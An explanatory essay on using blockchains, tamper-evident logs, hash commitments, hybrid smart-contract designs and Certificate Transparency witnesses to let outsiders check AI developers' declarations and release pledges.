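# Blockchains and trusted third parties for checking AI developers' commitments: when an immutable ledger is needed

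## What has to be checked when an AI developer makes a promise

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems make public promises about their own conduct, and outsiders often have little beyond the company's word to go on. A developer might say of a model it has just trained, "this training run used X operations", where an operation is one arithmetic step and X has more than 25 digits for a large model. This is a declaration, a claim of fact. The developer might also say of the model it plans to sell next, "we will not release model M before an outside tester has reported". This is a developer commitment. It binds the company's future conduct, and the company can break it long after people have forgotten the exact words.

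A blockchain, the kind of shared record that Bitcoin runs on, seems like an obvious tool for checking AI developers' promises because no single party can easily alter it. In hybrid enforcement, a design for commercial contracts, a blockchain handles some contractual actions and a trusted third party, such as an auditor or an escrow agent, handles the rest. Checking an AI developer's promise involves five tasks, and whether it calls for the same arrangement depends on them.

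| Job | "This training run used X operations" | "We will not release model M before an outside tester has reported" |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the wording and date | Stop the developer from swapping in a different X later | Stop the developer from adding an exception later |
| Record what happens | Log which chips ran, and for how long | Log the day of the tester's report and the day of M's release |
| Establish the facts | Find out whether the logs cover the whole run | Find out whether the tester examined M itself or an earlier version |
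| Judge compliance | Decide whether abandoned trial runs count towards X | Decide whether a preview for twenty customers is a release |
| Apply a consequence | Publish a correction, impose a fine | Forfeit a deposit, suspend sales |

Who could cheat, and who would notice, varies from job to job. Anyone who saved a copy of the pledge about M can detect a change in its wording, but hardly anyone outside the company can detect a false X, because the evidence is in the company's own data centres.

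Even establishing a promise's exact wording takes some care, because developers revise what they publish, often for good reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its test results, is dated April 7 and has a changelog for April 8. The company had corrected typos, clarified a name, updated an outside organisation's findings and removed a quotation that a different model had produced. These corrections are ordinary and openly listed, but Anthropic wrote the list itself, and a reader who kept no copy of the April 7 text cannot tell whether it is complete.

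### Ledgers, smart contracts and third parties

A ledger is a list of entries, traditionally of payments, though an entry can hold any data. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction written for the US standards agency NIST, lists what people must trust the owner to do when a ledger has a single owner. This includes keeping backups, entering every valid transaction it receives and leaving past entries unchanged.

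With an append-only log, which one company can run on one server, nobody can change or remove a past entry without detection. The log usually uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, its hash, and gives a completely different string if a single character of the file changes. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry, and the mismatch continues to the end of the log.

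A blockchain is an append-only ledger with copies on many independently run computers, which use a consensus protocol to agree on each new block of entries. NIST (2026) describes blockchains as "tamper-evident and tamper-resistant", a weaker claim than the usual "immutable". Bitcoin resists tampering because publishing a block takes a lot of computation. A computer must find by trial and error a number that gives the block a hash below a set target. Yaga and colleagues ran a simplified version of this puzzle on an old machine. It needed 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds to find a number that, placed after the word "blockchain", gave a hash starting with six zeros, and 934,224,175 guesses and 78 minutes to find one that gave seven. Anyone who wants to rewrite an old Bitcoin entry has to solve the puzzle again for that block and every later one, faster than the rest of the network adds new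 blocks.

Someone with enough computing power can still undo entries on a blockchain, and so can its users if enough of them agree. After an attacker took about $50 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016, a clear majority of users moved to a new version of the chain that returned the money. On a permissioned blockchain, where an owner or a consortium decides who may publish blocks, the people in charge can legitimately replace any number of blocks.

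Logs and blockchains can preserve a promise's wording and date and record events, but they can't establish whether the recorded information is true. If the developer enters false information, every copy will contain it.

A smart contract is a program that checks actions against agreed rules and can trigger a consequence, such as paying out a deposit. On a blockchain, all the computers that run the program must get the same result, so the program cannot fetch information for itself. A person or system called an oracle has to supply it. A smart contract could hold a deposit that the developer loses if the date of M's release comes before the date of the tester's report. This would automate the consequence and the mechanical part of judging, but it would not settle whether the preview for twenty customers was a release or whether either date is correct.

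A trusted third party is a body that both sides accept as a record-keeper, inspector or judge. It can in principle do all five jobs, and none of the other tools can replace it for establishing facts or deciding borderline cases. But it needs access to things the developer would rather keep secret, it charges for its time, and somebody may bribe, hack or pressure it.

### Hash commitments

A developer may be willing to commit to X today but not to publish it, because competitors could use the figure to infer something about the model's cost. The developer can instead publish a hash of X now and reveal X later. Hash functions are one-way, meaning there is no practical way to work out the input from the hash. Once the developer reveals X, anyone can hash it again and check whether the result matches.

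For a bare number the trick fails, because an outsider can guess. The hash of the single character "1" under SHA-256, a common hash function, begins 6b86b273. Anyone who knows this and sees that string on a developer's website knows the secret. The same goes for computing power. Suppose that X lies between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ and that the developer states it to three significant figures. There are then 2,700 possible values. At the speed of the old machine in the toy puzzle, about 200,000 hashes a second, an outsider can try them all in less than a fiftieth of a second. Six significant figures would hold out for 14 seconds, and nine for under four hours. The remedy is to hash the figure together with a random value:

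1. The developer draws a random value r, 32 bytes long, and keeps it secret.
2. It computes c = H(r ‖ m), where m is the text of the declaration, H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
3. It publishes c.
4. To open the commitment, it hands over r and m. Whoever receives them computes H(r ‖ m) and compares the result with c.

An outsider must now guess r as well as X, and r has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. At 300 quadrillion hashes a second, the whole Bitcoin network of 2015 would need about 10⁵² years to try them. The developer cannot find a second pair of r and m that gives the same c, because Yaga and colleagues estimate that the same network would need about 36 trillion years to find any two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The length of r must be fixed, because otherwise the developer could move the boundary between r and X and claim that a 1 at the end of r was the first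 digit of X. The recipe in Moss Piglet's *MetamorphicLog.Commitment*, the documentation of a software library, therefore combines the value with an "opening" of exactly 32 bytes.

The developer can open the commitment to an auditor alone, which keeps the figure secret while the commitment stays on the public record. However, the arithmetic does not stop a developer from publishing commitments to five different figures and later opening whichever one suits it. To detect this, readers need a list from which no one can remove unopened commitments.

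Anthropic already runs a list of this kind for another purpose. The company uses its Claude models to find security flaws in open-source software and commits to each finding while the software's maintainers work on a repair. The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of a document in a strict format, so that a reader who later downloads the document can compute the same hash. The company's rule is never to remove a hash, and a withdrawn commitment keeps its hash and date. The listed contents of the documents include no random value. Leaving it out is probably harmless here, because nobody could guess several paragraphs of technical description word for word, but it would be a serious mistake for a declaration of X.

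### The test of Wüst and Gervais

Both sample promises, then, need a record that stays put. The best-known guide to whether such a record should be a blockchain is a flow chart by two computer scientists at ETH Zurich. Wüst and Gervais, in *Do you need a Blockchain?* (2017), put these questions in order:

- Is there any state to store, that is, any data at all? If there is none, nobody needs a database, let alone a blockchain.
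- Are there several writers? If there is only one, an ordinary database is better.
- Is a trusted third party available that is always online? If so, the writers can leave the writing to it.
- Are all the writers known? If not, a permissionless blockchain, which anyone can join, is suitable.
- Do the known writers trust one another? If they do, they can share a database. If they do not, a permissioned blockchain makes sense, open to public reading where the public has to be able to verify it.

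The declaration of X requires storing a figure, but the developer is the only writer, so under the chart it needs no blockchain. The pledge about M has two writers if the tester enters the date of its own report, but a regulator or a standards body with a web server could keep the record for both, so it needs no blockchain either. The chart leads to a permissioned blockchain only if the developer and the tester distrust each other and cannot agree on such a body. Even then, it would be much simpler for each to post its date on its own website.

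The single-writer rule fits this case better than the reasons given for it. Wüst and Gervais prefer a database when there is only one writer because it is faster and a blockchain would add no guarantees. Speed matters for payments, where Bitcoin manages about seven transactions a second and Visa can handle peaks above fifty thousand, but not for a developer that publishes a few promises a year. The claim about guarantees is harder to apply here because the only writer is also the party that outsiders suspect of wanting to rewrite the record.

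### When the writer is the suspect

Suppose the developer records its promises in a hash-chained log on its own server and later wants to change an old entry. It edits the entry, then recomputes its hash and every hash after it. Without Bitcoin's puzzle, each hash takes the old machine about five millionths of a second, so it could rebuild a chain of a million short entries in about five seconds. The new chain would be consistent, so only someone who had kept a hash from the old one could detect the change. DSHR's Blog's *Do You Need A Blockchain?* (2018) explains that hashes make a record tamper-evident, but that in practice it is tamper-resistant because other people hold many copies.

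The database that the flow chart recommends would not supply those copies. Wüst and Gervais note that observers of a centralised system may get entirely different views and have to trust the central entity for the correct one. They also describe a use with only one author, who publishes the hash of a digital work on a public blockchain to prove later that it existed on that date. This is consistent with their single-writer rule because they define a "writer" as someone who helps to run the consensus protocol. A developer that sends a hash to Bitcoin is the entry's only author, but thousands of strangers are its writers. Counting authors can therefore give the opposite answer to counting writers. For a company that records its own conduct, the useful number is how many people outside the company hold the record.

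The record need not be kept on a blockchain. Gerard, in a reply also headed *Do you need a Blockchain?*, faults the test for ignoring append-only ledgers that are not blockchains, such as Git. Software developers use Git to keep the history of their code, and they routinely copy that whole history from one machine to another. Computer scientists had also worked on the problem of dishonest record-keepers before blockchains became fashionable. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), assume that nobody trusts the log's operator. Auditors challenge the operator to prove that particular entries are still there and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before. Crosby and Wallach's design handled more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits a second. It protects only entries made while the operator was still honest, and only if auditors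 actually ask for proofs. The auditors must also compare what they were shown, since an operator can show different readers different versions of the log (a split view) unless independent witnesses co-sign each state of it.

A cheaper method is to put a hash somewhere public that the operator does not control. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used a chain of hashes since 1995, based on an idea that Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published in 1991. A 2018 photograph shows the chain's then-current hash in the *New York Times*. To falsify the chain, Surety would have to alter newspapers in libraries and attics. The Australian government's guide, DTA's *Do you need blockchain?* (2019, awaiting revision), also suggests hashing and "widely witnessed media" to agencies that must prove published data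 is unaltered. Two proposals from September 2026, neither of them a standard, also place hashes outside the operator's control, but one uses a trusted third party for this small task and the other uses a blockchain. In *VTL* (2026), one operator keeps the log and sends hashes of it to an outside timestamp authority. In *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), the hashes go to a ledger that neither the log's operator nor any single authority controls.

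Without an outside anchor, readers of Anthropic's ledger of security findings have to trust the company for its dates. Anthropic (2026) states that the "date committed" beside each hash comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day on which it computed or first listed the hash. The description of the ledger also seems to have changed. A copy of Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* on the aggregator site ThreatCluster has what is apparently an earlier wording, under which the company published each hash "immediately" after an outside firm had validated the finding. The change may have an ordinary explanation, and nothing suggests that anyone backdated an entry, but readers can compare the two wordings only because someone else kept a copy.

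So the test's answer holds for the declaration of X in a narrow sense. The developer has no reason to build or join a blockchain to keep its own log, but it does need an outsider to hold the hashes. An existing blockchain could do this, and has an advantage over a newspaper or a timestamp authority when the parties cannot agree on an outsider to trust.

### Older tools under a new name

*Blockchain Revolution Without the Blockchain* (Halaburda, 2018), a Bank of Canada staff note, makes a broader case against using blockchain. Products sold as blockchain combine encryption (in which Halaburda includes hash functions), smart contracts and a distributed ledger. Most of the promised savings come from encryption and smart contracts, neither of which requires the ledger. A recurring bank payment, for example, is already a smart contract, because a program carries out the agreed terms with no further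 human decision. The distributed ledger is useful in itself when several parties keep contradictory records that are expensive to reconcile, but it also adds delay and duplicate storage.

The argument applies fairly directly to the two promises. The hash commitment to X is cryptography and works on any web page. A bank could hold the deposit behind the pledge about M and use a simple program to release it. But the bank cannot offer a record that people can rely on without trusting any institution. Halaburda grants that Bitcoin achieves this for practical purposes, and attributes it to the rewards that Bitcoin pays for the costly work of adding blocks. Blockchains without their own currency lack that incentive, and most of the applications proposed at the time had gone back to permissioned designs, which Halaburda regards as a return to the distributed databases of the previous three decades.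 The note is about costs in finance, though, and gives distrust of the record-keeper less attention than it deserves in the case of an AI developer. A developer can also use Bitcoin's resistance to tampering by publishing a hash there, without setting up a new chain.

Halaburda's other objection is harder to answer. Unlike a bitcoin, a land title originates outside the blockchain, so somebody has to attest that the plot exists and who owns it before anyone can trade the title, and every later user depends on that person. Halaburda calls this the gateway problem. Wüst and Gervais describe it in supply chains, where an employee records that the goods have arrived and a dishonest one can record anything. X has the same problem because someone at the company computes it before it enters the record. To check whether it is right, an outsider needs access to the machines or their logs.

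## A data-sale contract split between Ethereum and a trusted server

An inspector has to check a developer's machines or logs often, and sees things that the company would never put on a public record. Hybrid enforcement leaves this work to a trusted third party and uses the blockchain only for the few actions whose record nobody should be able to rewrite. *On and Off-Blockchain Enforcement Of Smart Contracts* (Molina-Jimenez, Ng and colleagues, 2018) works out this division for the sale of personal data.

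In their example, Alice collects readings from sensors in her home, keeps them in an online repository and sells access to Bob, whose company buys such data. The contract consists mostly of deadlines:

- Bob makes an offer. Alice has 36 hours to accept it, and silence counts as a refusal.
- Bob pays within 24 hours of her acceptance, and Alice acknowledges the payment within another 24.
- Alice opens the repository within 24 hours of collecting the payment and keeps it open for seven days.
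- Bob may send up to 24 data requests a day.
- The contract is complete when the seven days are over.

If Bob does not pay on time, or Alice does not acknowledge the payment, the contract ends early and they sort it out offline. The contract uses only clauses chosen to be precise enough for a program to check. It leaves out the vaguer language of most real contracts, which works only because people expect to interpret it. The word "release" in the pledge about model M is vague in this way.

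### A request and a payment

The off-chain half of the system is the Contract Compliance Checker (CCC), a program from Newcastle University that runs on the third party's server. It keeps a list of what each party currently has a right to do, must do or may not do. Whenever something happens, the CCC looks up the matching rule and updates the list. Suppose that Bob has paid and on the third day wants last night's temperature readings:

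1. Bob's software sends the request to a gateway, a program that stands in front of Alice's repository.
2. The gateway forwards the request to the CCC.
3. The CCC checks whether Bob has the right to make it. He does if the seven days are not over and he has sent fewer than 24 requests that day. The CCC returns "contract compliant" or "non contract compliant".
4. If the answer is "compliant", the gateway opens, the request reaches the repository and the readings go back to Bob.

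There is only one copy of the contract, so the CCC can handle requests at a high rate without several computers having to agree. Under the Wüst and Gervais test, a blockchain would be unnecessary here because a third party is available. But Alice and Bob have to trust that party to keep an honest record, and the sale stops if its server fails.

A payment takes a longer route. Molina-Jimenez, Sfyrakis and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation of Smart Contracts Using Hybrid Architectures with On- and Off-Blockchain Components*, built a working version with a slightly different contract. Alice confirms or rejects Bob's request within three days, and Bob pays or cancels within seven. Once he has paid, he has five days to collect a voucher, which he exchanges for the data. An ordinary Mac played the third party and handled everything except the payment. That went to Rinkeby, a test network for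 Ethereum on which the currency had no value:

1. Bob's software tells the CCC that he is paying.
2. The CCC does not judge this event at once. It calls a small smart contract on Rinkeby.
3. The smart contract sends back a confirmation.
4. The CCC removes Bob's obligation to pay from its list and adds the right to a voucher.

The smart contract received and returned only text, and no currency changed hands. The published code labels the payment function "constant", which in Ethereum's main programming language marks a function that leaves the chain's data unchanged. The test is therefore evidence that the two halves can exchange messages, but not about the cost, speed or security of a real payment. The CCC also controlled the exchange throughout, and the smart contract received only the information that the CCC passed on.

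### What belongs on the blockchain

The designer of a hybrid system has to decide which of the contract's actions run on the blockchain and which run on the trusted server. The most obvious criterion is the fee that a public blockchain charges for each transaction. Average fees had reached $4.15 on Ethereum and $54.90 on Bitcoin when Molina-Jimenez and colleagues wrote their first paper. Such a fee can be acceptable for a single large payment, but Bob may send 168 requests in his seven days. Checking them on Ethereum at $4.15 each would cost $697, probably far more than a week of household sensor data is worth.

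If the contract required Alice's repository to serve requests at a certain rate, a blockchain would be too slow to monitor the rate, though it could still record milestones such as the payment. The programming language can also limit what goes on-chain. Bitcoin's language has no loops, so the on-chain part must be simple, while Ethereum's can express rules of any complexity. Privacy is another consideration, although the 2018 papers mostly refer to other researchers for it.

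The last criterion is consistency, which is whether people reading different copies of a record see the same thing. Under eventual consistency, the copies may differ for a while but will match given enough time. Under strong consistency, every reader sees an entry once the system has confirmed it. Bitcoin offers only eventual consistency. Two computers can publish competing blocks at nearly the same moment, and the network later drops one, so a payment that Alice has already seen may disappear. She may have to wait an hour or longer before she can treat it as permanent.

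Some blockchains do offer strong consistency. Their computers exchange many messages before accepting an entry, to guard against members that fail or lie, and this becomes impractical as the number of computers grows. A single server holds the only copy of the record and doesn't need this exchange, so actions that need an immediate and definite answer are good candidates for the third party.

The first paper describes three ways to combine the halves:

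- **Passive log.** The CCC enforces the whole contract, and the parties copy the events that they consider important to the blockchain, where no program acts on them. This suits a party that does not fully trust the server, for instance because it stands on the other party's premises.
- **Payment channel.** Only the payment goes through the blockchain. Bob pays in bitcoin, waits for confirmation and submits the evidence to the CCC. The researchers recommend this only for payments that are much larger than the fee and do not recur.
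- **Mostly off-chain execution.** The designer puts an action on the blockchain only if it needs to be there. The payment is one candidate. Another is the closing of the repository, if Alice wants permanent proof of when it closed. The CCC handles the rest, including all of Bob's data requests.

An AI developer that logs its own training run is like a party that has the server on its premises, so the passive log suits it best. The copy on the blockchain would stop the developer from changing an event later. But if the developer alone chooses which events to copy, it can leave some out.

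### When the two halves disagree

Splitting a contract creates a timing problem that neither half has alone. Bob may correctly follow the sequence of request, confirmation, payment and voucher, but the CCC registers his payment only when the smart contract's confirmation arrives, which can take a long time on a blockchain. If Bob asks for his voucher before then, the right to request it is not yet on the CCC's list, so the CCC declares the request non-compliant. When Molina-Jimenez and colleagues fed the same four events to their system, it declared the voucher request compliant or non-compliant depending on which message arrived first.

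The researchers had already examined the contract with a model checker, a program that works through the possible orders of events and looks for contradictions or gaps. A model checker can rule out sequences that the contract forbids, such as a voucher without a payment. It did not catch this error because the contract allows the sequence, and the fault lies in the timing of messages between the two halves. They found the error only when they tested the running system.

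This case is easy to fix, since the CCC can queue the voucher request until the confirmation arrives, or Bob can keep trying. But the researchers see it as one example of a large class. Their contract was small, with a single on-chain action, and had six paths from start to finish if every action succeeded. It had 246 when they included failed actions and repeated attempts.

The pledge about M could have the same problem. Suppose the tester files its report on a blockchain while a regulator's server records the release. If the developer releases M a minute after the report, the server may not have received the report yet and would record a broken promise. But nobody needs a verdict within the minute, so the regulator could wait until both entries are permanent and then compare their times.

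### The asset-tracking experiment

The 2018 papers contain no performance measurements. In *Implementation and evaluation of smart contracts*, Solaiman, Wike and Sfyrakis (2020) built and measured three versions of one application: on-chain, off-chain and hybrid. The application is a contract between Alice, who runs a delivery service, and Bob, who is waiting for an asset, such as a container that passes through several ports. In the hybrid version, every event goes to the CCC first. The blockchain then records payments and cancellations, each stop on the route, the final delivery, and Bob's decision to take a refund or accept a late delivery. Bob's order and Alice's answer to it stay off-chain.

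Ethereum measures computation in units of gas, which users pay for at a price that changes with demand. To measure time, the researchers simulated a chain that added a block every 10 seconds, the fast end of Ethereum's range at that point. They ran each scenario five times for 10 assets.

| Scenario | Gas used by the hybrid, compared with on-chain | Time taken by the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Alice rejects the order | 23.6% less | Same as the off-chain version |
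| Bob cancels the order | 23.3% less | Over 80% less than on-chain |
| Full delivery | 32.1% less | A third of the on-chain time |

The gas totals include the gas used to register an asset and two locations, which both versions require. In the hybrid, a rejected order sends nothing to the blockchain, so all the gas in that row must come from registration. A company that registers an asset once and ships it many times would save a larger share of gas per order than these percentages show.

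Part of the saving came from removing a check. The on-chain version stores the stage each delivery has reached so that it can reject out-of-order steps. The hybrid doesn't store this because the CCC has already checked the order of events, and as a result the function for paying or cancelling uses 17.8% less gas. The blockchain therefore depends on the CCC having checked the order correctly, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that their design puts no proof of this on the chain.

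The time savings come mostly from waiting for fewer blocks. In the on-chain version, each step had to enter a block before the next step could begin, and the testers had to accept every transaction in a browser extension. The test events followed one another so quickly that a backlog built up. Real customers do not order, pay for and receive a container within a minute, so the researchers doubt that the delay would matter much in practice.

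The hybrid raised maximum throughput by only 1.78%. A block on the simulated chain had room for 6,721,975 gas, so the amount of gas a function uses determines how many calls to it fit in a block. Payments used less gas in the hybrid, so more of them fitted. But every delivery also has to record its stops with a function named addToRoute(), which does almost the same work in both versions. This function limits throughput because it uses the most gas of all the functions that each delivery needs. The hybrid had room for just one more call to it per block, which at 1.78% means 57 calls instead of 56.

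Solaiman and colleagues suggest that the CCC could collect the stops and send the finished route to the blockchain as one entry. This would remove the bottleneck, but only the third party would hold the record of a journey until it was finished.

### The case for a third party alone

Some of the same researchers also argued that many contracts need no blockchain. *The Benefits of Deploying Smart Contracts on Trusted Third Parties* (Molina-Jimenez, Sfyrakis and colleagues, 2020; first posted in 2019) presents a car-insurance contract written for Ethereum, with parts also written for the CCC. In the example, Alice wants to insure a rented car, Bob sells insurance, and a validator named Valia decides whether claims are genuine.

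Alice's application contains personal details, and she may choose to have Bob delete them within a day if he turns her down or when her policy expires. If she lets him keep them for longer, he must delete them within 14 days of her asking. The third party can erase her details from its database. Nobody can do this on a blockchain, because it is designed to preserve every entry. This also conflicts with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to request the deletion of their personal data.

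The usual workaround is to keep the document in an ordinary database and put only its hash on the blockchain. Molina-Jimenez and colleagues think that a hash of personal data would most likely count as personal data too, and they knew of no practical solution. An outsider could guess a car's registration number from its plain hash. Bob could add a secret random value before hashing, as in a hash commitment, and destroy that value when Alice wants her details deleted, but a regulator might not accept this as deletion.

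The conflict is narrower for AI developers, because a figure for computing power contains no personal data. But a record of which engineer approved M's release does, and a log of users' conversations with M may too.

The insurance paper's other main argument is that a third party can help settle disputes. In its example, a supermarket offers two hours of free parking, and a smart contract fines everyone who stays longer. Customers will complain if they are a few seconds late or if emergency vehicles held up the queue for the exit, so somebody needs the authority to cancel the fine. A third party that has seen all the events can decide such a case, or at least give a court the evidence.

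All this depends on a third party that both sides trust. Molina-Jimenez and colleagues concede that a country with widespread corruption may have no such party, and they accept the case for a blockchain there. They add that special hardware can stop a server's owner from altering the contract's code or reading its data, which would reduce the trust required.

### Fees and finality in 2026

Despite better technology, anyone can still read what is on a public blockchain and nobody can delete it, so these two reasons for keeping work off it remain. But the arguments about cost and speed rest on figures from 2018 and 2019, most of which are out of date.

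| Ethereum | 2018–2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for one transaction | $4.15 (average) | $0.012 (median, first quarter) |
| The same fee for Bob's 168 requests | $697 | $2.06 |
| Transactions per second | 6.4 | 25.8 |
| Wait until an entry is safe | About 30 minutes | 13 to 19 minutes |

The fee and traffic figures for 2026 come from *Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (Ambrosia and Mizrach, 2026). The first row somewhat exaggerates the fall in fees because it compares an earlier average with a 2026 median, and an average is usually higher. But the median fee in the paper also fell by 99.7% in two years, from $3.79 in early 2024. Over the same period, Ethereum doubled the amount of gas that fits in a block, to 60 million. According to *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), a guide on Ethereum's website, about 95% of transactions have moved to cheaper networks that run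 on top of the main one.

Ethereum's fees still jump. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* (2026) gives a median gas price of 0.062 gwei on November 26. A gwei is a billionth of Ethereum's currency unit, and at that price a simple transfer costs less than a cent. A week later, the price ticker on Basis Desk's *Ethereum Devs Set Glamsterdam Hoodi Fork for Dec. 15* (2026) showed 6.7 gwei, about a hundred times as high, although the two sites may not measure quite the same thing. A simple transfer then cost about 22 cents, and 168 of them would have cost $37. Those fees would still matter to Bob, but a developer that records a few promises a year can ignore them.

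A smart contract that has to work for years could also break if the Ethereum community changes the rules it runs under, even though nobody can easily rewrite the contract itself. Basis Desk reports in an AI-written article that new gas prices in Ethereum's next upgrade could break up to 15,000 existing contracts, and that Ethereum's developers decided to keep the change anyway. A deposit that an AI developer locks up to back a long-term pledge would face this risk.

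Speed remains a good reason to keep frequent events off-chain. Suppose a developer logged the use of 10,000 chips once a minute, with a separate entry for each chip. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so each block would have to take 2,000 entries. Even if each entry used only 21,000 gas, as a simple transfer does, the entries would use 42 million gas per block. The fee rises whenever a block uses more than half of its 60 million gas limit, so this log alone would push up the price for everyone until the developer could no longer afford it. A third party could instead collect the readings and put a single hash of them on the blockchain each day.

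Consistency has improved more than the waiting times suggest. In 2019 an application on Ethereum could only wait until a reversal seemed unlikely. Molina-Jimenez and colleagues put the time for 20 to 30 further blocks at four to five minutes, but say that practice at the time required a wait of about half an hour. Ethereum now has an explicit point of finality. Validators create its blocks and put up deposits for the right to vote on them. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule*, a block normally becomes final after 13 to 19 minutes, and if two conflicting blocks became final, validators could lose at least a third of all the deposits. The same page describes a weaker signal, available after about 13 seconds. It is reliable as long as messages between honest validators take less than eight seconds and honest validators hold at least 75% of the deposits.

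The wait for finality is partly deliberate. Ethereum's explainer *single slot finality* says that about 15 minutes gives validators on ordinary home computers enough time to process everyone's votes. That is too long for some users. For *Upgrading Finality 2*, Edgington (2026) interviewed 19 people and organisations that depend on Ethereum or help to run it. Services that move money between blockchains often wanted finality in 10 to 20 seconds, and a shop needs an answer within about three seconds. Some financial institutions were content with minutes, because they are used to payments that take days to settle. Finality is even less urgent for a promise not to release M before a tester has reported, unless the developer plans to release M within minutes of the report.

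## Web certificates: public logs without a blockchain

Websites rely on Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public, append-only logs that list the certificates they use to prove their identity. These logs don't need a consensus protocol like Ethereum's. CT faces the same difficulty as a log of an AI developer's promises, because the companies that supply the entries are the ones outsiders want to check.

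A certificate is a short file stating that a public key belongs to a web address. A certification authority (CA) signs the file with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the CA's public key. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) counts 43 CA owners in Chrome's programme, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any address. One careless or hacked CA therefore puts every website at risk. In 2011 an attacker broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says that attack motivated Certificate Transparency (CT), which is meant to expose false certificates after they are issued and does not directly prevent them.

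### From the issuer to the browser

A new certificate for example.com takes this route:

1. The site's owner applies to a CA, which checks that the applicant controls the address.
2. The CA sends a nearly finished certificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the certificate to its public list, traditionally within 24 hours.
4. The CA puts the SCTs into the certificate, signs it and delivers it.
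5. A visitor's browser checks the CA's signature and the SCTs. Many browsers insist on SCTs from at least two logs.
6. The owner of example.com, or a monitoring service, reads the logs and looks for certificates that the owner never ordered.

The fifth step gives CAs a reason to log everything they issue. If a certificate comes with no CT information, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*. The rule took effect in July 2018 for certificates issued after April 30 of that year. A CA can still issue a certificate in secret, but it won't work in the browsers most people use. An AI developer that leaves a training run out of its log faces no comparable penalty, since the model works just as well. CT's method would make developers' declarations complete only if somebody they depend on, such as a cloud provider or a large customer,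 refused unlogged models.

A signed certificate timestamp (SCT) is a log's promise to add a certificate, and the browser accepts it without waiting to check that the log has done so. Anyone who holds an SCT can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the internet's main standards body, treats failure to supply the proof as evidence that the log is not working correctly. Encryption Consulting explains that newer logs running software called Sunlight add the certificate before they sign the SCT, so the browser doesn't have to rely on the log to add it later.

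### A tree of eight entries

To supply these proofs cheaply, a log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. With eight entries, e1 to e8, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
             /                \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
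    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of e3, h34 is the hash of h3 followed by h4, and so on. (In practice the log puts a different byte in front of entries and pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.) The log signs the root. If a reader who has e3 and the signed root wants proof that e3 is in the log, the log sends three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The reader then computes

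- h3 = H(e3)
- h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)
- root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

and compares the last line with the signed root. If the log had altered or dropped e3, it would need to find other inputs that produce the same hashes, which is impractical with SHA-256. This is an inclusion proof.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, the proof for a log with a billion entries needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. In a simple hash chain, a reader connecting the first of a billion entries to the latest hash would have to work through all the entries in between, at least 32 gigabytes of data.

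A reader can also use the tree to check that a log has only added entries. Suppose the reader saved the root, H(h1234 ‖ h56), when the log had six entries. Once the log has eight, it sends h1234, h56 and h78. The reader recomputes the old root from h1234 and h56, then computes H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78)) and compares the result with the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. This consistency proof also grows by only about one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a reader can check a very large log without downloading it.

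### Split views and witnesses

A consistency proof connects two states of a log that the same reader has seen, but it can't show that other readers have seen the same states. Suppose a log's operator is helping an attacker who has a false certificate for example.com. The operator keeps two trees, and shows the one with the false certificate to the attacker's victims and the one without it to the owner of example.com. As long as the operator only adds to each tree, every proof succeeds for both groups. A victim and the owner can detect the deception by comparing the roots they were given, because two different roots for the same number of entries, both with the log's signature, prove that the operator cheated.

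Requiring SCTs from logs with different operators makes this harder, because all the operators would have to take part. When few companies ran logs, Google required every certificate to be in at least one of its own, so Chrome's users still depended on Google's honesty. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that an auditing system introduced in March 2021 allowed Google to drop this rule in April 2022. Chrome now checks a sample of the SCTs its users receive to see whether the corresponding certificates are in the logs.

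Witnesses offer a more direct remedy. A witness stores the last root it co-signed for each log. When a log presents a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and co-signs only if the proof is valid. This takes little computation because the witness doesn't have to read the entries. An honest witness that has co-signed one of the operator's two trees will refuse to co-sign the other, and a browser that requires witnesses' signatures will then reject that other tree.

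The number of signatures required has to be more than half the number of witnesses, or the witnesses have to publish what they sign so that others can compare. Otherwise, the operator could get enough signatures for both trees from honest witnesses. With ten witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, for example, the operator could take one tree to three witnesses and the other tree to a different three. With five witnesses and the same requirement, any two groups of three have a member in common, so at least one witness would have to cheat for both trees to pass.

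Today's browsers don't require witnesses' signatures, but the next generation of web certificates will depend on them. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple's policy for the new certificates requires three co-signatures. Google plans to use "mirroring cosigners", which sign the log's roots and keep a full public copy of the log. A website's owner can then search the copy instead of relying on what the log's operator chooses to show.

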